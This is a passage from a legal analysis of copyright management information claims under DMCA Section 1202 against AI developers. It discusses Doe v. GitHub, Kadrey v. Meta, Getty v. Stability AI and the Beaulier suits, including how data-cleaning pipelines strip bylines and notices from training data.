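- In "Framed View", a user tapped an article and saw the publisher's live page inside a frame in the app. The page came from Emmerich's server, and if Emmerich changed it, the user saw the change.
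- In "Full-Text View", the app showed the complete article from NewsBreak's own servers, under a NewsBreak web address. This happened only on Android devices between 2019 and 2021, and Particle called it a glitch that it had fixed.

The Fifth Circuit held that Framed View did not infringe Emmerich's right to display its articles, because a website cannot transmit a work that it does not have. Higginson compared Particle to a switchboard operator, who can connect a call only if someone answers. The court assumed that the publisher could have refused the request, and did not decide what happens if it could not.

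An AI product that opened the newspaper's page in a frame would probably be safe for the same reason, and the byline would normally still appear. A product that copies the text onto its own servers and shows it to users is closer to Full-Text View. The trial judge in *Emmerich* had already found that Full-Text View infringed copyright, relying on an earlier case between the same parties in which the copying was not fair use.

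#### Can a web address be CMI?

Emmerich also brought a removal claim, alleging that Full-Text View had removed its web addresses. It argued that these were CMI because they contained the article's title and the publisher's name. One address began with the domain name pressregister.com and ended in "jonestown-studies-speedbumps-safety-concerns". The trial judge had ruled that no web address could be CMI, because an address is used by computers to locate a document and does not identify its owner to readers.

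The Fifth Circuit declined to rule out that a web address can be CMI, but set what it called "a high bar". A complete exclusion would have been difficult because the court had held in 2020 that the name of a PDF file can be CMI. Higginson nevertheless thought Particle had the stronger argument about web addresses. Readers do not usually look for a copyright notice in an address, and its words often differ from the headline. Higginson cites a *New York Times* article about opera whose address contains the names of opera companies but not the article's title. Some addresses, such as YouTube's, are random strings.

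The domain name alone cannot be enough, because it may name a newspaper that has transferred its copyrights to another company, as *The Press Register* had done to Emmerich. Section 1202 also counts "links to such information" as CMI, but the court read this to mean a link to a page that displays CMI, such as a page of copyright terms. The trial judge must now consider whether Emmerich's addresses are stable, whether its copyright covers particular pages or the whole website, and above all whether the addresses clearly serve to identify a copyrighted work. Emmerich had found no court that had held a web address to be CMI.

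For the Oregon newspaper, a missing byline is therefore much better evidence than a missing web address. An address might help if it contained the exact headline and the newspaper's current legal name, but nearly everyone who could read such an address could also have read the byline.

#### What counts as intentional removal?

The Fifth Circuit also left open whether removing a web address that is CMI violates Section 1202(b)(1). It told the trial judge to consider whether any removal was intentional. Particle had warned that "the internet would become a DMCA quagmire overnight" if addresses were CMI, because people shorten and replace them all the time. The court noted that it uses substitute addresses in its own opinions to preserve web pages as they were when it cited them.

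Tushnet thinks that a general practice of removing web addresses should not trigger Section 1202, even if some of the addresses are CMI. Tushnet compares it to the failed claims over metadata stripped from photographs, as in *Stevens*. A developer could make the same argument about a text extractor that discards everything around an article, because it processes every page the same way and no one chose to hide a particular reporter's name.

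This argument seems strong for web addresses and invisible metadata but weaker for bylines, because an engineer who tests an extractor on news pages will soon notice that the reporters' names are missing. But noticing this does not establish the link to infringement.

### A developer distributes articles without their bylines

Now suppose that an AI company collects millions of news articles, including the Oregon newspaper's, and publishes them without bylines or copyright notices as a dataset for other developers to download. The third prohibition in Section 1202(b) fits well because the company is distributing copies of works. If the company deleted the bylines itself, the first prohibition applies too.

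*Doe v. GitHub* should not defeat this claim. The articles in the dataset are copies, even if they are used only for training, and each one had a byline that was removed. But the Ninth Circuit did not decide a case about a dataset, and it declined to consider the programmers' theory about inputs. Separately, the third prohibition may not cover a company that strips bylines and keeps the copies to itself, because it requires distribution or public performance.

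The newspaper would need to show that its article is in the dataset, that the website version had a byline, and that the company knew someone had removed it. Knowledge is easiest to show if the company wrote the cleaning software or described it in the dataset's documentation. It is harder to show if the company only passed on a dataset someone else had prepared, although the company might have difficulty explaining why millions of news articles had no bylines.

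The contents of the dataset also matter. Getty alleges that Stability AI trained its models on data from LAION, which is not a party to the suit. Thompson describes LAION's dataset as more than five billion pairs of links and text. Developers can use the links to find pictures, but the dataset does not contain the pictures themselves, so someone who shares it is not obviously distributing copies of them. The Oregon newspaper would have a much better claim over a dataset that contained its full text than over one that contained only a headline and a link.

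Fair use could still defeat the newspaper's claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the Northern District of California reasoned that if the copying is fair use, there is no infringement for the removal to conceal or assist. A distributor might argue that everyone who downloads its dataset will use it for lawful training. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, even in the same district. *Kadrey* also concerned Meta's own copying, whereas anyone who downloads a public dataset can republish the articles.

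### A model adds a false credit

In the last case, the chatbot writes about the speed bumps and puts someone's name on the result. It might reproduce the newspaper's article and credit the wrong reporter, or invent an article and credit it to the newspaper. Section 1202(b) is a poor fit if the name never replaced another one on an existing copy. The relevant provision is Section 1202(a), which prohibits providing or distributing false CMI, whether or not anyone removed anything.

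*Doe v. GitHub* therefore does not apply to this claim. The programmers sued over information missing from Copilot's output, whereas Section 1202(a) covers false information. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss false credits, so this is an inference from the statute and the limits of the case.

False CMI claims are difficult because they require proof of intent. Section 1202(a) requires the defendant to know that the CMI is false and to act "with the intent" to bring about or conceal infringement, while under Section 1202(b) reasonable grounds to know of the link to infringement are enough. Getty lost its false CMI claim against Stability AI for this reason, at least for a time.

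Getty says that Stability AI's image models sometimes produce images with a distorted Getty watermark. Getty Images (2026) accepted that it had to allege both knowledge and intent, and argued that it had. On April 23, 2026, Thompson agreed about knowledge, because Getty had alleged that Stability AI was aware of the watermarks. But Getty appeared to concede in its complaint that the watermarks were by-products of memorisation during training, and Thompson found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Stability AI meant them to help anyone infringe or to hide an infringement.

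Getty had relied on cases about Section 1202(b), including *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, but Thompson replied that they involved a different kind of intent. The judge cited *McGucken v. Shutterstock* for the stricter standard. A California court may find that 2026 Second Circuit decision persuasive but need not follow it. Thompson contrasted Getty's complaint with an earlier California case, *Splunk v. Cribl*, in which the defendant had allegedly added its own copyright information to conceal that it had copied source code.

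The judge dismissed the claim without prejudice and gave Getty until May 7, 2026 to amend it. The order predates *Doe v. GitHub* and does not bind other judges, but its reasoning creates a problem for plaintiffs. When an AI-generated picture contains a familiar watermark, the usual explanation is that the watermark appeared very often in the training data. This helps prove that the developer used the plaintiff's pictures, but it also suggests that no one intended the watermark to appear.

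The Oregon newspaper would need facts that suggest a purpose. It might find an instruction for the chatbot to credit copied articles to a publisher that had licensed its work, or messages in which employees discussed using false credits to avoid complaints. Evidence that the company knew about the errors and did nothing would show knowledge but, under Thompson's reasoning, probably not intent.

Trademark law may give the newspaper a better claim if the chatbot puts its name on articles it did not write. Loeb & Loeb's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026) notes that Stability AI asked the judge to dismiss every claim except copyright infringement, and that the judge dismissed only the false CMI claim. Getty's trademark claims survived because customers might think that Getty was associated with the pictures. Getty did not have to show, for those claims, that Stability AI intended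 to assist copyright infringement.

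## Can a developer still be liable for stripping CMI from training data?

A developer may still be liable. Neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Second Circuit has decided whether a developer violates Section 1202(b) by deleting bylines and copyright notices from its training data. That conduct fits most of the statute's first prohibition, on removing CMI, well. The difficulty for plaintiffs is linking the removal to infringement.

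### How the credits disappear

Developers train language models on text from enormous numbers of web pages. Much of each page is clutter, such as menus, advertisements and cookie warnings, so developers usually clean the pages with automatic tools in several steps.

First, a program called a crawler saves a copy of the web page, including the headline, byline and footer. Another tool then extracts the main text. It tends to keep long blocks of ordinary sentences and discard the top and bottom of the page, which have many links and few sentences. Finally, filters delete text that would teach the model little. One common filter removes lines that recur on many pages, because the repetition adds nothing useful and the model may memorise them. Another removes lines that are very short or lack a full stop, since these are often buttons or menu items.

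Suppose that the Oregon newspaper's page about speed bumps goes through these steps:

| Part of the page | After crawling | After extraction | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu: "News, Sport, Subscribe" | Kept | Deleted | – |
| Headline: "Council approves speed bumps" | Kept | Kept | Deleted (no full stop) |
| "By Ana Ruiz" | Kept | Kept | Deleted (too short) |
| "The council voted on Monday to install six speed bumps on Mill Road." | Kept | Kept | Kept |
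| "Parents had complained about traffic near the school." | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "Copyright 2026 Mill County Courier. Do not republish without permission." | Kept | Kept | Deleted (repeats on every article) |
| Footer with a link to the terms of use | Kept | Deleted | – |

The model trains on two sentences of reporting from the page. The rules removed the page's title, author, copyright owner and terms of use, all of which are CMI, although no rule mentioned copyright or authors.

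A different extraction tool might drop the byline earlier, or store it in a separate field that isn't used for training. Some rules target CMI more directly, such as one that deletes every line containing the word "copyright". For code, a developer can delete the comment block at the top of each file.

### Is this removal from an existing copy?

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about new works does not resolve this question, because Copilot's output never had a header to remove, while the crawler's copy of the newspaper page did have a byline.

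The companies' account of the statute helps plaintiffs. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of removing CMI, such as stripping the watermark from a PDF and deleting the title from an e-book. It also accepted that someone who downloads a photograph and deletes the metadata has removed CMI. A developer that downloads an article and deletes the byline seems to be doing the same thing. OpenAI also pointed out that "copies" in copyright law are the material objects that hold a work. A web page saved on a company's disk fits that definition.

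An extraction tool usually leaves the saved page unchanged and writes the extracted text to a new file. Developers could therefore reply that the saved page still has its byline and that the new file, like Copilot's output, never had one. Some of OpenAI's other examples support this reply. OpenAI argues that a person who photographs a painting in a gallery, but not the label beside it, has removed nothing, even if the photograph is an exact match. It also cited *Faulkner Press v. Class Notes*, a Florida case about a company that sold notes summarising an electronic textbook. The judge rejected the removal claim because the company had copied material into a different form and had taken nothing off the textbook.

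The reply is probably not good enough. The notes in the Florida case were a different product from the textbook, whereas an extraction tool copies whole sentences unchanged and leaves out the rest. The argument would also make liability depend on how a program saves its files, since overwriting a page could be unlawful but saving the result as a new file could not. Someone who cropped a photographer's signature out of a picture and saved the result as a new file would also escape liability, yet OpenAI lists that kind of cropping among its examples of removal. In a suit by the news site The Intercept, a New York trial judge accepted in 2025 that separating articles from their CMI for a training dataset would be a removal.

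### Did the developer mean to do it, and did it have permission?

Section 1202(b)(1) covers only intentional removal. A rule that deletes lines containing "copyright" easily meets this requirement because an engineer chose the target. The rules in the speed bump example are harder to classify because they targeted repetition and short lines. The newspaper would argue that a company intends what it knows its software will do. A developer that ran someone else's tool and never checked the results has a better defence.

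Bersh thinks courts have required so little proof of intent under Section 1202 that, for language models, the violation itself may be enough to prove it. If that is right, developers would have little success arguing that they removed CMI only as a side effect of cleaning the data. But Bersh is criticising how courts have applied the statute, and a judge could treat that criticism as a reason to require more proof.

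A developer is liable only if it also removed the CMI without the authority of the copyright owner or the law. A newspaper does not authorize the removal of its bylines by letting anyone read its website, though it might do so in a contract licensing its archive for training.

Open-source code is more complicated, because some licences require the notice only when a person passes the code on. A developer that keeps its training copy private could argue that such a licence allows it to delete the notice. Tigar once asked the programmers' lawyer whether training on their code broke the licences. The lawyer replied, "Perhaps it doesn't," and both defence briefs quoted that answer.

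### What infringement would the removal help or hide?

The programmers' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) argued that the companies knew, or should have known, that stripping CMI from the code would conceal their own infringement and make it easier for Copilot's users to infringe.

The first theory resembles *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, in which a false credit hid the defendant's unlicensed copying. But BuzzFeed showed that credit to its readers, while outsiders rarely see a company's training data. If nobody outside the company can see the data, it is hard to identify anyone from whom a missing byline would hide the copying. The theory also fails if the copying was fair use, as the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* reasoned.

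Plaintiffs have a better argument, based on what the model writes later. A model trained on text with copyright notices will sometimes write copyright notices. According to the programmers' complaint, Copilot did this with licences until July 2021. If a chatbot repeats several paragraphs of the speed bump article and adds "Copyright 2026 Mill County Courier", the user learns where the text came from, and the newspaper has evidence of copying. Deleting the notices before training makes the chatbot less likely to add one, so the deletion could help to conceal infringement even though nobody outside the company ever reads the training file.

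For this to work, the newspaper must show that the model is likely to repeat its articles and that the notices would otherwise have appeared with them. Both points matter in the Ninth Circuit because, under *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, a general possibility that missing CMI will help infringers is not enough. The *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025) argued that this rule makes particular sense for technology that removes CMI incidentally in ordinary operation, since running it does not suggest a culpable wish to help infringers. For example, a developer cleaning text would want to delete repeated lines and footers even if every page it collected were in the public domain.

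Still, *Stevens* does not guarantee developers an early dismissal. Tigar declined to apply it to the programmers' first complaint, partly because plaintiffs do not normally have to describe a defendant's state of mind in detail in a complaint. GitHub and Microsoft argued to the Ninth Circuit that this was a mistake because the test is objective, so a complaint should have to describe actual infringements or a pattern suggesting that more are likely. The panel decided the case on another ground.

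The same requirement limits who could be liable under the input theory. In a statement about its brief supporting the companies, CCIA (2025) warned that everyday acts such as making memes and altering images may remove CMI and expose people to legal risk. A linguist who strips bylines from news articles to count verbs removes CMI much as an AI developer does, but the linguist's software does not write articles for the public, so it would be very difficult to show that removing the bylines will help anyone infringe.

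### Is anyone harmed?

Developers argue that stripping CMI from training data harms nobody. When they strip a news article, the copy on the newspaper's website still has its byline, no reader has seen the stripped version, and the reporter's reputation is unchanged. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* gives this argument some support. In that case, a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that people had no standing to seek damages if the agency had never sent their misleading files to anyone. A stripped article on a developer's server seems quite similar to one of those unsent files.

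Plaintiffs can answer that the first prohibition bans the removal itself. Congress required distribution or public performance in the third prohibition but not in the first, and it set minimum damages that do not depend on the size of the loss. This argument is strong on what the statute forbids but weaker on standing, because plaintiffs also need to point to something they lost, such as control over their work or the chance to be paid for it.

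The Second Circuit held 2–1 on December 4 that Raw Story and AlterNet had plausibly alleged a real injury from OpenAI stripping CMI from their articles before training, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). The GitHub programmers' standing rested on a risk that Copilot would reproduce their code, so a California plaintiff who complains only about a private training copy can't simply rely on *Doe v. GitHub*.

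### What the companies told the Ninth Circuit about training

The companies' main response to the input theory was that the programmers had never raised it and had earlier said the opposite. OpenAI quoted the programmers' lawyer telling Tigar that the models had "ingested all of the code", including the licences. It also argued that if Copilot produced licence text until July 2021, as the programmers alleged, the licences were presumably still attached to the code during training. That allegation helps to explain how stripping could conceal copying, but it is also evidence that nobody had stripped this code, at least for the early versions of Copilot.

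By the third version of their complaint, the programmers had dropped their request for damages under the DMCA and wanted only an injunction requiring Copilot to include CMI with its output. OpenAI also argued that the programmers lacked standing to challenge the deletion of CMI before training, because this injunction would do nothing about it, and that the issue was moot, meaning that no order could make a difference any more. This was a good argument against these programmers, but other plaintiffs can avoid it by asking for damages or for an order that covers future training.

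GitHub and Microsoft called the theory "unpled, waived" and noted that it took up three paragraphs at the end of the programmers' brief. They said the programmers had not specified which company stripped CMI from the code, how, or why this was likely to help or hide infringement. They also cited two New York rulings, in suits by The Intercept and *The New York Times*, in which judges dismissed claims against Microsoft because the publishers had not alleged that Microsoft itself removed any CMI. Plaintiffs who sue several companies over one product can expect this defence from any company that didn't prepare the data.

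In these passages, none of the companies argued that deleting a notice from a training copy falls outside the word "remove". They had little reason to, because they said the case included no such claim, so their silence isn't a concession. But they had asked the court to define removal as taking CMI off an existing work, and the court did. Plaintiffs who claim that CMI was stripped from training data can now quote that definition against them.

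### What discovery would have to show

The simplest way to show what CMI a page lost is to compare the crawler's copy with the text that the model trained on. The developer may not have both, however. If it obtained a cleaned dataset from someone else, it probably removed no CMI itself.

The cleaning software and its change history would show who wrote each rule and when, and messages and test reports might show why. The developer would have a good defence if an engineer wrote that one tool left less clutter than another, but if an engineer wrote that a new filter would stop copyright notices from repeatedly appearing in the model's answers, the plaintiff would have the missing link between removing the notices and infringement. The music publishers suing Anthropic rely on allegations about its choice of tools.

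If there are no such messages, an expert could train two small models on the same articles, one with the notices and one without, and then give both the opening sentences of the plaintiff's articles. If the first model often continues with the newspaper's text and its copyright line, while the second produces the text alone, that would be good evidence that deleting the notices hides copying. The developer would object that a small model may behave differently from its own. If neither model repeats the articles, the plaintiff will struggle to show that the deletion concealed anything in the model's answers.

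A developer may already have run a similar comparison to see whether its filters improved the model. The plaintiff would want those results as well, because they could show what the company knew when it decided to keep the filters.

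## What does the ruling change for authors and visual artists?

The ruling changes little for most authors and visual artists, because many had lost or dropped their removal claims before September 2026. Trial judges in California had rejected the claims for several reasons, and the Ninth Circuit addressed only one of them, the identicality requirement. The most fully developed claim, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, failed because the judge found that Meta's copying was fair use. That claim could return if an appeals court rejects the fair use finding.

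### Claims that failed before the ruling

In 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, they alleged that OpenAI removed CMI from the books during training. They also alleged that every ChatGPT answer was an infringing derivative of their books, and that OpenAI therefore distributed works without CMI whenever ChatGPT answered a question.

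Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed both removal claims in February 2024. The authors had given no facts showing that OpenAI designed its training process to remove CMI, and the ChatGPT summaries in their complaint named them. The judge added that even if OpenAI had removed the information, the authors had not explained how this gave the company reason to know that ChatGPT's answers would help anyone infringe. The distribution claim failed because the authors did not allege that OpenAI had distributed copies of their books. They left the removal claims out of their amended complaint.

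The names in the summaries were weak evidence about training, because a model can learn from reviews who wrote a novel even if the developer deletes every title page. Bersh, criticising a similar argument in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, adds that a credit in a model's answer is usually a prediction of what tends to appear there. But the judge's other reasons were stronger and did not depend on identicality. A complaint like Tremblay's would probably fail today as it did in 2024, and *Doe v. GitHub* now gives judges another reason to reject the part about ChatGPT's answers.

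The identicality requirement did defeat the artists' removal claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists had sued several companies over image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick dismissed the removal claims because the artists had not shown that the generated pictures were identical to their own. By then the same question was on its way to the Ninth Circuit in the programmers' case, so the artists made a deal with the defendants. Levi and Broitman report that the artists agreed to drop the claims with prejudice, and the defendants agreed not to hold the omission against them if they later asked for the claims to be reconsidered.

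The Ninth Circuit did not adopt the rule that had defeated the artists, but its own test is no easier for them to meet. A newly generated picture never carried an artist's signature, so the developer did not remove one from it. The artists would do better to allege that someone stripped credits from copies of their pictures before training. They would still have to show that the stripping was intentional, which is difficult when routine resizing drops the metadata, as in *Stevens*.

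### The stripped books in Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. Meta had tried to license books from publishers but found this harder than it expected, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies whether or not the books are in copyright. It used torrenting, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file often upload pieces of it to others at the same time.

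The authors' early claims that Meta had removed copyright information lacked detail. Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* recounts that in November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed one by the novelist Michael Chabon and two other writers, along with most of their other claims. After more than a year of discovery, the authors in *Kadrey* made the much more specific allegation that Meta had deliberately deleted copyright notices and similar lines from the pirated books so that Llama would not repeat them and reveal what it had been trained on.

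In March 2025 Chhabria let this claim proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) accepts only the theory that the removal concealed infringement. The authors had also argued that the removal made infringement easier because books without copyright notices are better training data. Chhabria answered that better training data does not make it easier to infringe. The authors seemed to concede that they had not adequately alleged that the removal helped anyone other than Meta infringe.

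The concealment theory survived because Chhabria thought the allegations together supported a "reasonable, if not particularly strong, inference" of concealment. The authors alleged that Meta knew Llama was especially prone to memorising CMI and repeating it unless Meta removed it first, and that Meta had taken other steps to stop Llama from revealing that it had trained on copyrighted books. Meta pointed out that it had publicly disclosed one dataset used for an early Llama model, but Chhabria replied that Meta could still have had reasons to hide others.

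Chhabria also held that the authors had standing, because he considered removing CMI an interference with property, much like copyright infringement. The Second Circuit's revival of Raw Story's case makes that conclusion look safer.

*Doe v. GitHub* would not have stopped the authors' claim against Meta. The Ninth Circuit requires removal from an existing copy, and the authors alleged that Meta had removed copyright notices from copies of their books. They had also proposed a specific link between the removal and infringement. But they had lost for a different reason by the time of the ruling.

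### Fair use defeats the claim

On June 25, 2025, Chhabria held that training Llama on the books was fair use. He found the use "highly transformative" and the authors' evidence of harm inadequate, as reported in Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so other authors can still sue Meta and offer better evidence, for example that AI-written books reduce sales of their own.

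Two days later he also rejected the removal claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) relies on Section 107 of the Copyright Act, under which fair use is not infringement. Because Meta's copying was fair use, removing copyright management information could not have helped or concealed an infringement by Meta.

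Chhabria gave two further reasons for this reading. First, it would be odd for Congress to protect people who make fair use of a work and then punish them because they "removed some boilerplate in doing so". Second, a separate section makes it a crime to violate Section 1202 wilfully and for commercial gain, and he found it inconceivable that Congress meant to make someone a criminal for assisting a lawful use.

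The authors relied on *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*, the New Jersey decision that had rejected fair use as a defence to a removal claim. The judge in *Murphy* had observed that Section 1202(b) does not require the removal to result in infringement. Chhabria agreed but thought this was irrelevant. Someone might strip the credits from a film and upload it to a pirate website that closes before anyone watches it. That removal was meant to assist an unlawful act that never happened, whereas the copying of the authors' books did happen and was lawful.

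### Does a later finding of fair use excuse an earlier removal?

One difficulty with Chhabria's reasoning is that Meta prepared the books before any court had decided whether training Llama on them was fair use. Liability under Section 1202(b) depends on what a defendant knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, the removal "will" do, which suggests that a court should look at the defendant's knowledge at the time of removal. If engineers at an AI company deleted copyright notices to hide what they thought was infringement, a finding of fair use two years later would not change their intent.

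The word "knowing" is a problem for this argument because people can't know something that is false. If Meta's copying was fair use, nobody at Meta could have known that deleting a notice would conceal an infringement, even if they believed it would. The intent that Section 1202(a) requires for false CMI is different, because a person can intend to conceal an infringement that turns out not to be one.

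The authors' better argument rests on the alternative wording, "reasonable grounds to know". A weather forecast can give someone reasonable grounds to expect rain even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a company that downloads pirated books might have good grounds to think it is infringing, even if a court later excuses it. Chhabria's order does not fully answer this argument. He relied on Ninth Circuit cases holding that people do not infringe wilfully if they reasonably believe their use is fair, and reasoned that an actual fair use should protect them too, "at least" where they also believed the use was fair. An engineer who deletes notices to hide what they take to be piracy does not believe that.

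Judging knowledge at the time of removal could also help developers. Suppose a company prepares its training data in 2026, relying on the fair use rulings of 2025, and an appeals court overturns those rulings in 2028. The company could say it had no reasonable grounds to know at the time that it was infringing. Plaintiffs will find it hard to rely on later rulings against developers if they also want judges to ignore later rulings in developers' favour.

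On balance, Chhabria's reading seems right for a defendant accused only of concealing its own copying. If that copying did not infringe, liability under Section 1202(b) would punish only a mistaken belief about copyright law, which would be an odd use of the statute.

The reading is less convincing when someone else might infringe, as in *Murphy*. A New Jersey radio station scanned a magazine photograph of two of its presenters, cut off the photographer's credit and posted the picture online. It then invited listeners to alter the picture and send in their versions. Even if the station's own use was fair, a listener who wanted to republish the picture elsewhere could no longer tell whose permission they needed. Section 1202(b) refers to "an infringement of any right", without expressly requiring the infringer to be the person who removed the CMI.

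Similarly, training a language model might be fair use, while a user who extracts a chapter of a novel and sells it infringes the copyright. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not use this argument because they had not adequately alleged infringement by anyone else. They would also have had trouble proving it, since in tests Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of their books. Authors whose books a model reproduces at length would have a better case, but they would still need to show that deleting the notices made infringement by users likely.

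### What would a reversal on fair use do?

Chhabria's June 2025 ruling on the removal of copyright notices depends on the fair use ruling. If the Ninth Circuit decided that Meta's training was not fair use, his main reason for rejecting the removal claim would no longer apply. The authors would then have to prove allegations they had mostly not yet proven, including that Llama would have repeated the notices if Meta had left them in and that Meta had reason to know this. Meta could still argue that it deleted the notices only to clean the data.

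A narrower reversal would help the authors less. Chhabria treated the downloading of pirated books as part of Meta's lawful purpose of training Llama. That same week, William Alsup, another judge in the district, accepted that training on books was fair use but held that Anthropic's downloading of pirated books for a permanent library was not. If the Ninth Circuit followed Alsup, Meta's downloading might infringe copyright even though its training did not. The authors would then have to show that deleting copyright notices concealed the downloading in particular.

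Chhabria has already rejected a similar argument about torrenting. The authors also accuse Meta of uploading parts of their books to other people while it downloaded them, and the fair use ruling did not decide whether that was lawful. In a footnote to the removal order, Chhabria wrote that the removal claim would fail even if the uploading was unlawful. If Llama had printed a copyright notice, readers might have learned that it had trained on the book, but not that Meta had shared the file with others.

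The authors would have a somewhat better argument about downloading. If Llama printed the copyright notice of a book that Meta had never licensed, the author would want to know where Meta got the book. But the notice alone would not prove that Meta pirated it, because bought and pirated copies have the same notice.

### The attempt to appeal in 2026

In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal early, as the GitHub programmers had done, so that the Ninth Circuit could consider his ruling on downloading from shadow libraries. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026), they did not seek to appeal his finding that they had too little evidence that AI-written books would dilute the market for theirs, but reserved the right to do so later. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over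 AI Training* reports that they cited the conflict between Chhabria and Alsup as a reason for the Ninth Circuit to step in. Meta opposed the request.

On July 8, Chhabria denied the book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal. *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces the order, in which he called the question "a difficult one" and conceded that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment fairly soon in at least one of the Meta cases before him, and wanted the Ninth Circuit to receive the issues together "as part of a tidy package".

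That may take a while in *Kadrey* itself. Chhabria will not hear arguments for summary judgment on the torrenting claims until February 25, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). A final judgment would let the authors appeal both the rejection of their removal claim and the fair use ruling. The Ninth Circuit could then decide whether fair use rules out a removal claim, a question it did not reach in *Doe v. GitHub*. If it upheld the fair use ruling and held that fair use does rule out a removal claim, the decision would affect many other plaintiffs, because developers in the Ninth Circuit could defeat removal claims about their own copying by proving fair use.

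### A 3D artist's suit fails on intent

Austin Beaulier, who makes digital 3D models, sued Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the games company Roblox on March 26, 2026. He published his models under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work under conditions such as crediting its creator. He also chose a "NoAI" setting on the website Sketchfab. This added a machine-readable tag to each model's page to indicate that developers should not use the model for AI training. He alleges that the companies found his work through Objaverse-XL, a large academic dataset of 3D models, and removed the credits and licence terms while preparing his work for training.

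Like the GitHub programmers, Beaulier had licensed his work to the public and did not sue for infringement. But his complaint, unlike theirs, centred from the beginning on the stripping of training data.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed Beaulier's suit against Meta in August 2026, three weeks before the *Doe v. GitHub* ruling. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that Breyer accepted that the tag and the licensing data were CMI, that Meta had allegedly removed them, and that it had grounds to know this. But Beaulier had not shown that the removal was intentional. By Beaulier's own account, Meta converted the files into a format that its software could learn from, which lost all the metadata. Breyer said this was closer to an "unintended side effect". He had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier case about software that cropped photographs into thumbnails.

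The claim under the third prohibition also failed. Breyer read "distribute" to require a transfer to the public, such as a sale or a loan, and Beaulier alleged only that Meta had used the stripped models internally.

Breyer's decision is compatible with Chhabria's in *Kadrey*, although Beaulier lost and the book authors were allowed to proceed. The book authors said that Meta had targeted copyright notices, whereas Beaulier described a conversion that discarded everything except the shape and appearance of his models. This difference will often favour writers over visual artists. A copyright notice in an e-book is ordinary text, so it usually stays in the training data unless a rule deletes it. A 3D model's licence is often in separate metadata, which a developer can lose by changing the file format.

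Beaulier had 21 days to amend his complaint, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). The deadline fell around the time of the Ninth Circuit's ruling. As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of an amended complaint or of a later ruling in his suits that cites *Doe v. GitHub*.

If Beaulier does continue, the ruling will probably weaken his claim over the NoAI tag. Sketchfab put the tag on a web page, and the file Meta downloaded may never have included it. The Ninth Circuit requires removal from a copy of the work, so Meta could argue that it removed nothing from its copy. Beaulier would have a stronger claim over a creator's name or licence stored in the file. He would also need evidence that someone at Meta chose to delete that information, such as an instruction to exclude licence data when the new format had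 room for it.

The other three suits are also in the Ninth Circuit. The suits against NVIDIA and Roblox are in California, and the one against Microsoft is in Washington state. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing both the NVIDIA case and the music publishers' case against Anthropic, so the judge's treatment of *Doe v. GitHub* in the publishers' case may indicate how Beaulier will fare.

Roblox (2026) had asked for dismissal on broader grounds than those Breyer accepted. It argued that failing to preserve CMI during a conversion is not removal, and that Beaulier could not blame it for what Sketchfab and the dataset's makers had done. It also said Beaulier was in effect accusing it of concealing its infringement "from itself", since it never showed the stripped files to anyone and he did not allege that its model produced infringing copies. This last argument is probably the most dangerous for Beaulier,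 because it would still apply if he proved that Roblox had removed his name deliberately.

### New suits against Meta

Many pending suits by authors involve only infringement claims. In the proposed class action against NVIDIA, for example, the judge ruled in May 2026 on three kinds of infringement claim and no CMI claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). Other suits still include DMCA claims. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists one in a complaint that the writer Catherine Denial and two other authors filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2025.

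Authors are still filing CMI removal claims in California after *Doe v. GitHub*. On October 19, 2026, about a month after the ruling, 231 authors filed four nearly identical suits against Meta there, as reported in PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026). They accuse Meta of downloading pirated books to train Llama, helping others to infringe by torrenting, and removing CMI. They also say that from about mid-2025 Meta bought printed books in bulk and scanned them to train its newer Muse models, in an operation they call Project Vellum.

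The removal claim over the pirated books will probably depend on whether these authors can defeat fair use with better evidence of harm than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had. If they can, *Doe v. GitHub* should not prevent them from arguing that Meta stripped notices from the files it downloaded.

The scanned books are a harder case for the authors. Alsup held in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them, so Meta could argue that it believed its own scanning was fair use. The outcome may also depend on when the copyright page disappeared. If Meta scanned the whole book and software later deleted the page, the authors can identify a digital copy that lost its CMI. If the person operating the scanner skipped the page, Meta could argue that its digital copy never had any.

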